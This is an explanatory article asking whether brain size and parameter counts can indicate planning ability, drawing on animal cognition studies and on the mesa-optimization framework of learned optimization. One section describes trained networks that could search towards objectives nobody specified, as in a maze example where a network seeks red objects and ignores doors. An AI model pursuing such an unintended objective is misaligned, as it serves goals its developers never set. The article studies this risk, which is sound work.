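# Brain size, neuron counts and parameter counts as measures of planning ability

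## What do brain size and parameter count have to do with planning?

Brain size is the mass or volume of an animal's brain. Parameter count is the number of adjustable values in an artificial neural network, such as a language model. Neither measures planning, but biologists use brain size as a proxy for intelligence, which is harder to measure, and compare species to work out which conditions favoured the evolution of intelligence. Some AI researchers would like to use the results, because training conditions similar to those that produced animals that plan might also produce networks that plan, including towards goals nobody gave them.

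Brain size is appealing largely because it is easy to measure. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) used braincase volumes from 3,506 individual primates of 183 species. Testing that many primates for planning ability would be impractical, and extinct species cannot be tested.

### Planning and habit

Planning means choosing an action by first representing its future consequences. Georgia Tech's *How Does Your Brain Decide Between the Road Not Taken* uses the drive home from work to explain how people navigate. Suppose a driver turns left at the same petrol station every evening. She may have pictured both ways home, remembered that the other road has been jammed for three days, and picked the quicker one. Or the sight of the petrol station may trigger the turn out of habit, as it has hundreds of times before. An observer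 would see the same left turn in both cases until something changed. On an evening when she has promised to stop at a shop on the other road, she turns right if she is planning, but if she is acting on habit she turns left and remembers the shop only when she is halfway home.

Such habits develop through associative learning, which strengthens links between cues, actions and rewards without simulating the future. Flexible planning works on problems for which neither evolution nor training supplied a ready response, so it requires more than occasionally looking ahead.

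The same split appears in mice. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 mice that had learned to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group had practised on the final reward schedule for two days and the other for seven. Each mouse was then allowed to drink its fill of one flavour before spending ten minutes with the lever, which no longer gave rewards. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one. For the heavily trained mice, the flavour made no difference. The experimenters then reversed the rule, so that a drink came automatically every 20 seconds and each press restarted the clock. The heavily trained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks.

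Both groups had looked much alike while they were learning, but different processes produced their presses. The team could change the process in heavily trained mice by suppressing activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that supports habits. These mice then became sensitive to the value of the drink again.

A mouse that stops pressing because it has had enough chocolate has represented one consequence of one action, which is a very short plan. Longer plans are harder to establish because other strategies can produce the same behaviour. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) point out that an animal with long practice on a small puzzle may learn a separate habit for each of its few configurations. To address this, they built a maze of 36 towers joined by removable walkways,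 set a new random goal on every trial, and used layouts in which the shortest route often leads away from the goal for part of the way. Over 59,651 journeys, the mice strongly favoured the shortest route. In the later layouts they chose it well above chance on their first day, which is hard to explain by habits carried over from an earlier maze. Mice have small brains for mammals, so this result is a reason to be careful about judging planning ability by brain size.

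### Neurons, synapses and parameters

Brains and artificial networks both consist of many simple, connected units, which makes it tempting to compare their sizes. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons along fine branches and, if a signal is strong enough, passes one on along a longer fibre. A synapse is the small junction at the end of that fibre, where the signal crosses to the next cell. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and trillions of connections, according to Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* The neuron count is less certain than its wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the studies behind it and argued that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion.

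An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on strings of numbers. Its parameters are the numbers set during training. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) compares them to knobs, and most of them are weights, which determine how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how engineers start with random values and have the model guess the next word in a piece of text. After each guess, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely, repeating this trillions of times. Nobody chooses the final values by hand or can tell from them how the model will respond to a new prompt.

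A parameter is therefore closer to a synapse than to a neuron. Popular comparisons tend to miss this because brain size is usually given in neurons and network size in parameters, most of which are connections. Although a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a network with 86 billion parameters is not the same size in any useful sense.

### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Most of the AI vocabulary in this comparison comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. A chess program that compares lines of play and picks the most promising is an optimizer. So is gradient descent, the standard training procedure,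 which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to improve its score on a task.

This definition concerns a system's internal process, whatever its behaviour looks like. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, yet it searches through nothing and represents no objective. The search happened earlier, when somebody looked for a shape that would hold the water in. Filan credits this example to Abram Demski in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* and adds a harder case, his own liver. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and he finds it hard to imagine anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. Under a test based only on effects, the liver would count as optimizing his bank balance. Filan takes this as a reason to define optimization by the algorithm a system runs.

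Training searches for a network that does well on some task, and the network it finds may itself work by searching. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. They call a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they gloss as "below". The term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among possible networks, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses in its own search. Programmers specify the base objective, but nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to yield good scores during training.

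Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example of how the two objectives can differ. Programmers train a network on mazes, reward it for reaching doors, and happen to use only red doors. A network that searches for routes to red things earns the same reward as one that searches for routes to doors. The two networks behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, where the first may competently find its way to a red object instead of a door.

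Planning and mesa-optimization overlap but are not the same. A network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best one according to an objective it represents is doing both. But a network could search for an answer that fits a set of constraints without representing the future. It could also represent where one action leads without comparing options against an objective, so evidence that a network plans does not by itself show that it is a mesa-optimizer.

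The boundary is also blurry. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define", and his paper acknowledges that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists. Filan had hoped for a definition that would let people tell whether a system is an optimizer by inspecting its workings, but in a later review of his own post he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

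### The inference from animals to networks

Hubinger and colleagues describe the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers as "very poorly understood". Knowing these conditions would let engineers predict or discourage such networks. Evolution looks like a natural place to look for clues, because it has produced at least one species that plans, and Hubinger and colleagues use it to illustrate their terms. They describe evolution as a base optimizer that selects organisms for how well they spread their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, rely on fixed responses that selection has tuned in advance. Humans also search for actions that serve their own objectives, which are not evolution's. For example, people decide not to have children. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses the illustration and adds the taste for sweet food, which helped our ancestors find scarce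 nutrition and now makes people overweight.

To get from there to a prediction about AI takes several steps:

1. Across species, some selection pressure (a feature of an environment or training task that favours some abilities over others) goes with larger brains.
2. Larger brains indicate more planning.
3. Training resembles evolution closely enough that what favoured planning in animals will favour it in networks.
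4. So a similar pressure in training should produce networks that plan.

Biologists have two main hypotheses about why large brains evolved. According to the ecological intelligence hypothesis, which *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* credits to Milton, they evolved to help animals forage, for example by remembering where the fruit trees are. According to the social brain hypothesis, they evolved to help animals cope with cooperation, deception and competition in groups.

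The evidence does not settle whether ecology or social life better explains differences in brain size. Grabowski and colleagues list seventeen earlier studies of primates, some of which attribute brain size to diet or range, some to social life and some to both. Their own analysis of 128 species supports both explanations, since species with more complex social systems have larger brains for their body size and leaf-eating species have smaller ones. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) links the growth of primate brains to living in large groups for protection from predators, but finds that substantial growth was possible only for species that ate more fruit. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) examines 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish, many of them solitary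 and short-lived. Species in shallow water and on the seafloor had larger brains, but brain size did not vary with sociality. Basava and colleagues do not interpret these correlations as causal.

Diet also makes these results harder to apply to AI. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that leaf-eaters have small brains because a gut that can digest leaves uses a lot of energy, so less is available for the brain. If so, part of the correlation between diet and brain size reflects the animal's energy supply and is little evidence of what the animal had to think about. Neural networks don't divide energy between digestion and computation, so there is no obvious reason to expect that part of the correlation to carry over to them.

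The inference depends most heavily on two steps, one of which is the step from larger brains to more planning. Grabowski and colleagues write only of the "presumed greater cognitive ability" of large brains. They may be right, but animals also use their brains to see, hear and move, and a species could have a large brain for reasons that have little to do with planning. The measurement is also disputed, since a whale's brain outweighs a human's and biologists disagree about how to correct for body size. The inference needs evidence that animals with larger brains do better on tasks that habit and associative learning cannot solve.

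Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, but they write in a footnote that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an evocative picture and, to some extent, an existence proof. An existence proof shows that one optimizer can produce another, but not how often this happens or under what pressure, and a forecast about training would need both. Hubinger and colleagues also note that evolution selects DNA, which builds a brain only indirectly, and they think this bottleneck may have favoured compact, general solutions such as search. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets each parameter directly. Their claim that some training tasks favour search rests on separate arguments, including a toy model of diverse environments, and none of these depends on brain size.

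The argument also relies heavily on the word "resembles". Biologists report their findings in grams or cubic centimetres of brain, so anyone who applies those findings to AI has to say which property of a network corresponds to brain size. Parameter count is the obvious candidate. But in ordinary training, engineers fix the parameter count beforehand and gradient descent changes only the parameters' values, whereas natural selection changes the size of the brain over many generations. A demanding training task therefore cannot enlarge a network as a demanding habitat might enlarge a brain. If the task does turn the network into a planner, it does so without changing the network's size.

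## Do the birds and apes that pass planning tests plan?

Testing whether brain size tracks planning in animals requires a way to measure planning. Many attempts to measure it resemble an Estonian folktale retold in Science News' *Mental Leap*. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed. In a "spoon test", an animal first learns that a certain tool gets food out of a certain device. Experimenters then offer it the tool among other objects at a time when it cannot use the device, and make it wait. An animal that takes the tool may be planning to use it later, as the girl did, but it may only have learned that the tool is good to have.

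### Apes with tools, ravens with bottle caps

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, gave such a test to bonobos and orangutans. They taught the apes to use a tool to get a treat from an apparatus, then blocked the apparatus and laid out the right tool with three useless ones. After the ape chose, the experimenters sent it to a waiting room, removed whatever it had left behind, and let it back in an hour later with the apparatus unblocked. To get the treat, the ape had to carry the right tool out and bring it back. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, the five bonobos and five orangutans did so more often than chance would predict. An orangutan named Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. With an overnight wait of 14 hours, Dokana still succeeded more than half the time, and a bonobo named Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts.

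Mulcahy and Call ran a last test to check whether the apes had merely associated the tool with food. They used apes that had not taken part in the earlier tests. These apes got a reward for coming back with the right tool and never had to use it. If association were enough, they should have done about as well as the others, but most failed.

Ravens are a useful comparison because they don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Earlier evidence of planning in birds came mostly from species that hide food, for which evolution may have supplied a special skill. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, worked with five hand-raised ravens, four in each of two tasks. In one task the bird put a stone into a box to release food. In the other it handed a bottle cap to a person, who gave it food in return.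 The birds had 5 practice trials with the stone and 35 with the cap, and a chance to find out that some other objects were useless. The experimenters then offered them a tray of objects in a different place, and the box or the person turned up later. The ravens chose as follows:

| On the tray with the stone or cap | Wait before use | Stone chosen | Cap chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless objects | 15 minutes | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
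| Useless objects | 17 hours | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| Useless objects and a small treat | 15 minutes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Useless objects and a small treat | None | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The birds did not always use what they had chosen. In the first test, for example, they exchanged about 78% of their caps after the 15-minute wait. One female worked out how to open the box without a stone, so the experimenters dropped her from the later stone tests.

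Kabadayi and Osvath had several reasons for calling this planning. On the first trial of each task, the birds chose the right object in all eight cases and went on to use it in six, so they had little chance to form a habit during the test. They always took the treat when the tray held no stone or cap, so they did want it. They also passed up the treat more reliably when they could use the stone or cap straight away. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the delay should have made no difference if the birds simply liked the object for itself.

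In Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?*, psychologists Alex Taylor and Jonathan Redshaw object that the ravens could have learned to associate the stone with very good food. Redshaw suggests destroying the box in front of the bird, after which a raven that plans should have no use for the stone. Some evidence from children supports this objection. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl et al., 2020) describes an experiment in which children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they had reason to like, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random even though they remembered the problem, so they would have appeared to plan if only the correct object had been attractive.

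### A learner that cannot look ahead

Lind (2018) put this objection into mathematical form in *What can associative learning do for planning?* He wrote a program that learns by association, gave it the same training and tests as the apes and ravens, and compared its choices with theirs.

The program keeps two kinds of long-term memory. One holds a value, *v*, for each action in each situation, such as picking up a stone on seeing one. This is instrumental conditioning, or learning what to do. The other holds a value, *w*, for each situation itself, such as standing in front of the box. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which a neutral sight or sound comes to matter because of what follows it. After every action, both values move a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever came next:

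- new *v* = *v* + 0.2 × (*u* + *w′* − *v*)
- new *w* = *w* + 0.2 × (*u* + *w′* − *w*)

Here *u* is the inborn value of the next situation, which Lind set at 6 for the good food, and *w′* is its learned value.

Suppose a raven sees a stone, picks it up, comes to the box, puts the stone in and gets food. The value of putting the stone in starts at 1 and rises after this first success to 1 + 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 2, ignoring a small amount that the program subtracts for each action. The box's value also rises, from 0 to 1.2 if it started out worthless. The next time the raven picks up a stone and comes to the box, the box already has value, so the value of picking up stones begins to rise too, even though food never directly follows that action. With enough repetition, the values of both actions approach 6. Psychologists call this backward spread of value "conditioned reinforcement". It is why clicker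 training works. An animal that has often heard a click before being fed will learn new behaviour just to hear the click.

The program picks an action at random, with odds that grow exponentially with *v*. If *v* is 6 for picking up the stone and 2 for taking the small treat, the program is about 55 times (*e*⁴) as likely to pick up the stone. It has one number for each option, which summarises past rewards, and it never represents what will happen after the wait.

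This is enough to reproduce most of what the animals did. The program tends to choose correctly from the start of testing, because practice has already made the stone and the cap valuable and the other objects worthless. A 17-hour wait does little harm because the values are stored in long-term memory. The program passes up the small treat, which looks like self-control, because the treat has a lower value than the stone. It passes up the treat less reliably when there is a delay, a pattern that Kabadayi and Osvath took as evidence that ravens take time into account. Lind attributes this to the test design, because choosing the right object could lead to food every time without a delay but only every second time with one.

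When Lind removed the second memory, *w*, the program never learned to value the stone and increasingly took the treat. Researchers who reject associative learning as an explanation often have this simpler version in mind.

The match depends on some assumptions. Lind assumed that the animals could already handle objects and find their way between rooms. He gave the program ready-made categories such as "tool" and "distractor", which a real raven has to work out from what it sees. He didn't know how many times the ravens had tried the useless objects, or how much they preferred the better food, so he assumed five tries and food values of 6 and 2. With the stone, the program did worse than the ravens, perhaps because the birds had grown up among people and were used to strange objects. The match was worst on the apes' last test, in which the apes brought back the right tool in only 2 of 16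 trials. Lind replies that this test made the link between tool and reward less clear, and that two of the four apes never attempted the problem, so their failure is hard to interpret.

So an animal could pass both tests without planning. Lind concludes only that "one cannot rule out" this explanation. A Stockholm University press release describes the study as rejecting human-like planning in ravens and apes, but this kind of simulation cannot show that such planning is absent, because a program that makes the same choices as a raven may make them in a different way. Lind cites programs that beat human masters at Go as examples of associative learning, but those programs also search through future positions, so they are weak evidence of what learning can achieve without looking ahead.

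Some of the disagreement is about the word "planning". Osvath and Kabadayi later defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that an animal cannot currently perceive, in domains for which it has no predisposition. Lind points out that his program satisfies this definition. It would not satisfy a definition that requires the animal to represent consequences. To test for that difference, he recommends tests without rewards, like the one in which mice that had drunk their fill of a flavour stopped pressing the lever for it. His program would keep choosing the stone after the food it earned had lost its appeal, until new experience lowered the stone's value.

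### Crows with several good tools

New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild, so experimenters can give them harder problems. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues tested whether crows could use one tool to fetch another when they could see only one stage of the problem at a time. In the first version, the crow started with a short stick. Behind a wooden screen, one compartment held a stone in a tube, another held a longer stick, and a third held meat in a box that only a dropped stone would open. After a minute to look around, the crow had to use the short stick to pull the stone from the tube, then carry the stone to the box, ignoring the longer stick.

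Eleven crows began with this version, and eight eventually got 16 trials out of 20 right, most within 40 trials. The mirror image, in which the crow uses a stone to get a stick, was much harder, and only four of the eleven solved it. Gruber and colleagues then gave eight crows trials that mixed these two versions with a third, in which the crow could use the stone to get the food directly and both hidden tools were useless. Four solved the mixture, the fastest in 25 trials. In the last experiment, two different devices each held the same kind of tool, and the crow could get it out of only one of them with the tool it had. Three crows scored 18, 17 and 16 out of 20 when they started with a stick, but only one passed when they started with a stone.

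In their second season, Gruber and colleagues also stopped the trial if a crow carried its tool to a compartment, looked and then changed its mind. The crow therefore had to choose its first move before it set off.

They call the results the first conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead while using tools, which seems too strong. Because the stages were out of sight, the crows weren't just reacting to each object as it came into view. But they earned meat for correct runs over dozens of trials, and in a version where stones always lead to meat, a stone can become valuable in the way Lind describes. The crow would still have to remember for a few seconds which compartment the stone was in, but remembering where something is doesn't require simulating what to do with it. The mixed trials are harder to explain this way, because the right first move depended on where the food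 was. But there were only three kinds of trial, two of them familiar, and a crow could have learned a separate response to each.

Boeckle and colleagues designed a more direct test. Their team included researchers who had interpreted the earlier results generously and others who had been sceptical, and they registered the method in advance. They first taught crows to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. In the next stage of training, a crow saw the tube with food in it for a minute, then moved to the next room. Five minutes later it could choose one object from a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a piece of apple, and ten minutes after that it could go back to the tube. Because this stage always used the tube, the stick was the tool most closely linked to food in this routine. The test used the same routine but alternated the platform and the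 dispenser, for five trials each.

A crow that chose tools based on past rewards should have kept taking the stick. Of the nine crows that started, four completed the training, and three of those chose the right tool in 9, 7 and 7 of their ten trials. The fourth chose it in 3. Boeckle and colleagues compare these scores with the 2 out of 10 expected from random choice, but that is a weak comparison, because a crow that took the stone every time would score 5. One successful crow, Uranus, came close to that, with eight stones and two hooks. But together the three successful crows chose the hook ten times, nine of them on trials with the dispenser, which would be an unlikely coincidence if they were ignoring the device they had seen.

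Nothing would make Lind's program switch, because it responds only to what is in front of it, and the objects were the same in both kinds of trial. The experiment therefore separates the two accounts better than any of the other tool tests. But a crow that had learned to use stones with the platform might pick one up because it still remembered the platform, without thinking about what would happen ten minutes later. Boeckle and colleagues consider associative learning unlikely but say they cannot completely rule it out. Like Redshaw, they suggest removing or destroying the device while the crow watches, to see whether the crow then prefers the apple.

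### Can animals keep events in order?

Lind has since made a broader argument against planning in animals with Anna Jon-And, which would apply however well animals did on such tests. They think nonhuman animals are too bad at remembering order to simulate a plan with several steps, a limit they call the "sequence bottleneck". They conclude that these animals cannot run mental simulations at all, and that associative learning better explains the studies that suggest otherwise.

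Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, argue that each sight or sound leaves a trace in an animal's memory that fades within seconds or minutes. On this account, a pigeon that sees a green light and then a red one has a weak trace of green and a stronger trace of red, but no record that green came first. These traces are often enough to tell two sequences apart, but relying on them leads to characteristic mistakes. In one experiment they discuss, zebra finches learned to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB and to ignore AAB, ABB, BAA and BBA. A bird that had learned the rule "same sound at the start and the end" should also respond to ABBA. The finches mostly ignored ABBA, which ends in BBA, a pattern they had learned to ignore.

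Lind and Jon-And also suggest why animals might have evolved such a crude memory. An animal that distinguishes ten stimuli has ten situations to learn about if it attends only to the latest one, but a thousand if it keeps track of the last three in order. Longer sequences of actions are harder to discover for the same reason. With ten possible actions and one rewarding sequence of ten steps, trial and error would take about ten billion attempts.

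The poor performance on tests of sequence memory looks real. *Memory for stimulus sequences*, a review of experiments on eight bird and five mammal species, found widespread difficulty, though it had no data on apes. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) have since reported, in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, that after 2,400 trials bonobos had not learned to tell blue-then-yellow from the other orders of the two colours.

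These failures are harder to interpret. Reindl and colleagues suspected that arbitrary colours make the task needlessly hard, so they used sequences in which the order visibly mattered. An experimenter put a paper towel and some food into an upright tube, one after the other. If the towel went in first, it caught the food and the animal could have it; otherwise the food fell through. No chimpanzee learned to tell the sequences apart within the planned 300 trials, though one did after 324. This only weakly supports their case, and Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied with *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*.

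The children's results in the same study are a bigger problem for the bottleneck argument. When the link between the sequence and the reward was arbitrary, children found the task difficult until they were 10 or 11, but they can choose a tool for a future problem well before that age. Failing to learn an arbitrary sequence is therefore poor evidence that someone can't plan.

Jacobs, Persson and Gärdenfors (2025) dispute the conclusion more directly in *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck*. They see "overwhelming evidence" that mammals and birds make model-based simulations, using an internal model of their surroundings to work out where actions would lead. They cite predictive maps, cognitive control and brain activity during sleep, and infer that the bottleneck is narrower than Lind and Jon-And think.

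A predictive map records which situations tend to follow which. The best-known neural evidence for maps of any kind comes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Pfeiffer and Foster found in 2013 that before a rat set off for a remembered goal, its place cells fired in quick succession along a path towards the goal, and the rat then tended to take a similar path. This suggests that a rat's brain can represent at least one kind of sequence faithfully. The memory experiments used arbitrary lights and sounds, and an animal that confuses the order of those might still remember the stages of a route in order.

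Place-cell sequences don't prove that rats plan, since a rat could be recalling a route without using it to decide. To show that the sequences matter, experimenters have to disrupt them and see whether the rat's choice changes. Researchers looking for planning inside a neural network have the same problem. Findings in rats also conflict on whether the sequences can run through places the animal has never visited, which flexible planning would sometimes need. A predictive map can be useful without any simulation, because an animal can store which places usually follow its current one and look them up.

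Cognitive control includes holding back a habitual or tempting response in favour of a goal. It is weaker evidence of simulation, since Lind's program passes up a treat without simulating anything. Activity during sleep is more interesting, because a sleeping animal has no tray of objects in front of it, so its brain must be generating the sequence. The brain could still be storing memories rather than comparing options.

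The claim that no other animal can simulate the future looks too strong, at least for rodents finding their way around. The mice that chose efficient routes on their first day in a new maze are further evidence against it. The evidence for ravens and crows is weaker, because nobody recorded from their brains in the tool experiments, and recordings of place cells in rats don't show how a raven chooses a bottle cap.

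### Test scores and brain size

Comparing species' planning ability by their test scores is therefore risky. The ravens in these experiments did better than the apes despite having far smaller brains, which could count against brain size as a proxy, but at least some of the gap may come from differences in training. The ravens had more practice, and only they had been able to learn beforehand which objects were useless. Lind's program, which used the same settings for both species, also did better in the raven experiment.

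A correlation in the other direction, with larger-brained species scoring higher on spoon tests, would be just as hard to interpret. Those species might plan more, but they might also learn faster, explore more or be more interested in the apparatus. A memory that fades more slowly would help a crow in Boeckle and colleagues' experiment, because the crow has to remember a device for five minutes whether or not it simulates using it. Detour tests of self-control, in which an animal has to go around a barrier to reach food, have the same problem.

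Equal training would rule out one of these explanations. To test the others, experimenters need situations in which a planner and an associative learner would choose differently. For example, they could spoil the food or destroy the box after the animal has learned what the tool is for. To relate the results to brain size, they would need to run such tests on many species, and the best tool experiment so far tested four crows.

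## Does brain size predict flexible behaviour?

Biologists have compared dozens of species on problems simpler than these planning tests, such as reaching around a barrier or opening a box. They often say these problems measure "behavioural flexibility". *Behavioral flexibility* (Lea, Chow and colleagues, 2020) traces uses of the term that range from learning of any kind to inventing new ways of getting food. An animal can be flexible in most of these senses without planning. Whether brain size predicts success on these problems depends on the task, the group of animals and how the researchers correct for body size.

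### Brains and bodies

Large animals tend to have large brains, partly because a large body has more muscle to control and more skin to monitor. In *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, Willemet (2013) calls this the "somatic factor" and notes that the spinal cord also grows with the body. According to *Whatever you want*, body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates. Researchers studying intelligence have therefore usually tried to correct brain size for body size.

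Dividing brain mass by body mass is the simplest way to correct for body size, but it overrates small animals. BuzzFeed News' *Does (Brain) Size Matter* (2015) puts the brain at about 2.7% of body mass in marmosets and 2% in humans, so the ratio wrongly ranks marmosets as more intelligent. Carleton University's *Brawn over brains* gives nearly 15% for some ants. Small animals have higher ratios because brain mass increases more slowly than body mass from smaller to larger animals, an example of the uneven scaling biologists call allometry.

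Harry Jerison, of the University of California, Los Angeles, took allometry into account in his encephalization quotient, or EQ, which became popular in the 1970s. For mammals, with both masses in grams, it is:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

The part in brackets is the brain mass expected for a mammal of that size. Because body mass is raised to the power of two thirds, a mammal eight times as heavy as another is expected to have a brain only four times as heavy. An EQ of 1 means the brain is as large as expected.

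The table applies the formula to three primates. The capuchin and gorilla brain masses are braincase volumes from *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* by Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), converted at one gram per cubic centimetre. The human brain mass and all three body masses are round figures for adults.

| | Body mass | Brain mass | Expected brain mass | EQ |
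|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 kg | 1,350 g | 194 g | 7.0 |
| Capuchin | 3 kg | 67 g | 25 g | 2.7 |
| Gorilla | 120 kg | 490 g | 292 g | 1.7 |

Humans have the highest encephalisation quotient (EQ), which is much of the measure's appeal. But the capuchin, a small South American monkey, has a much higher EQ than the gorilla. This ranking doesn't depend on the exact body masses, since a gorilla with the same size brain would have to weigh only about 60 kg to match the capuchin's EQ. Capuchins are good with tools, but great apes generally do better on cognitive tests. Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, cite these two animals as a case where EQ doesn't match cognitive ability.

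The gorilla has a low EQ because its body is so large. If a species doubled in weight and its brain stayed the same, its EQ would fall by 37%. Bodies may have outgrown brains in this way during evolution. *Why big brains* describes evidence that carnivores' brain size has lagged behind changes in their body size, and reports that earlier work found no such lag in primates. Dunbar's newer analysis does find one in some primate lineages, where bodies grew first and brains later, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Analysis Supports Brain Lag Hypothesis in Primate Evolution* (2026). A low EQ can therefore be a sign that a species has recently become bigger.

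Willemet argues, more fundamentally, that no single exponent fits all mammals. When he drew one line through monkeys, apes and insect-eating mammals such as shrews, the largest-brained monkeys and apes fell below it and the smallest-brained insect-eaters fell above it. Each group has its own relationship between brain size and body size, so a formula for mammals in general gives the wrong expected brain size for most of them.

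*A farewell to EQ* proposes finding the exponent instead by comparing males and females in primate species where males are much bigger but presumably no cleverer. The difference between their brain sizes should show how much extra brain a bigger body needs. This gives an exponent of about 0.27, far below two thirds, and the resulting measure fits cognitive tests better than EQ does. With that exponent and the masses in the table, the gorilla scores 2.7 times as high as the capuchin, and the human more than three times as high as the gorilla. The choice of exponent can therefore reverse the ranking of two species.

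### Primates and absolute size

The case for absolute brain size comes mainly from primates. Researchers had tested different species in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. In *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others*, psychologist Robert Deaner (2006) sorted published experiments into nine kinds of task, including finding a way through a maze and working out a tangle of patterned strings. He grouped experiments with similar procedures and subjects, then estimated the overall ability of each genus (a group of closely related species) from how it compared with others on the same tasks. No genus was especially good at one kind of task, but some did better overall. Discover's *What are the smartest primates* describes a ranking of 24 genera, with great apes clustered at the top and lemurs at the bottom.

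In 2007 Deaner, Karin Isler, Judith Burkart and others compared such rankings with several measures of brain size and found that absolute brain size predicted them better than brain size corrected for body size. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* draws a similar conclusion from the wider primate literature, where the best predictors are absolute brain size and the neocortex ratio. This ratio compares the size of the neocortex, the mammalian brain's outer layer, with that of the rest of the brain.

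Deaner told Grand Valley State University that "completely controlling for body size is almost certainly a mistake", but that some correction is probably necessary because a larger body creates more "neural traffic". Without a correction, he said, it would be puzzling that men have larger brains than women but no consistent advantage in IQ, or that elephants and whales have larger brains than people.

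The ranking combines many tasks, so a quirk of one apparatus matters less. But it measures planning only indirectly, because a monkey might solve a maze by working out in advance where a path leads or by learning the turns from repeated rewards.

### Reaching into a transparent tube

MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) avoided the problem of mismatched experiments by giving the same two tasks to many species. Their study, *The evolution of self-control*, tested 567 animals from 36 species, of which 23 were primates and only seven were birds.

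In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the middle of an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, so the animal can see the food, and gives the animal ten trials. It fails a trial if it bumps into the wall instead of going to an end. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food under one container, then watches the experimenter move the food to another. It fails if it doesn't search the new container.

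Across all species, absolute brain size was the best predictor of success, and relative brain size had no significant effect. Among primates alone, relative size did predict success, though less well than absolute size. Great apes did best.

Kabadayi and colleagues suspected that the small number of birds had affected the result, so they gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The table combines these birds' scores with those of the ten best species in MacLean and colleagues' study.

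| Species | Correct trials | Braincase volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 cm³ |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 cm³ |
| Orangutan | 99.1% | 377.4 cm³ |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 cm³ |
| Capuchin | 95.9% | 66.6 cm³ |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341.3 cm³ |
| Coyote | 95% | 85.2 cm³ |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 cm³ |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 cm³ |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 cm³ |
| Domestic dog | 79.1% | 87.0 cm³ |
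| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 cm³ |
| Western scrub jay | 76.7% | 2.9 cm³ |

Jackdaws have brains about 94 times smaller than gorillas' but did slightly better. The scrub jay nearly matched the wolf, and the wolf did worse than the coyote, a close relative with a smaller brain. Absolute brain size clearly can't explain the scores in this table. The task is also too easy to separate the best species. Ravens and chimpanzees both got everything right, so the scores would not show whether one is much better than the other at holding back.

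Brain size seemed to predict success better within birds. Kabadayi and colleagues combined their three species with the seven from the earlier study and found that both absolute and relative brain size predicted success, but absolute size fit the data better. In the commentary *Bird brains*, Chappell (2016) concluded that absolute size influences performance within a group of related animals but cannot explain differences between groups.

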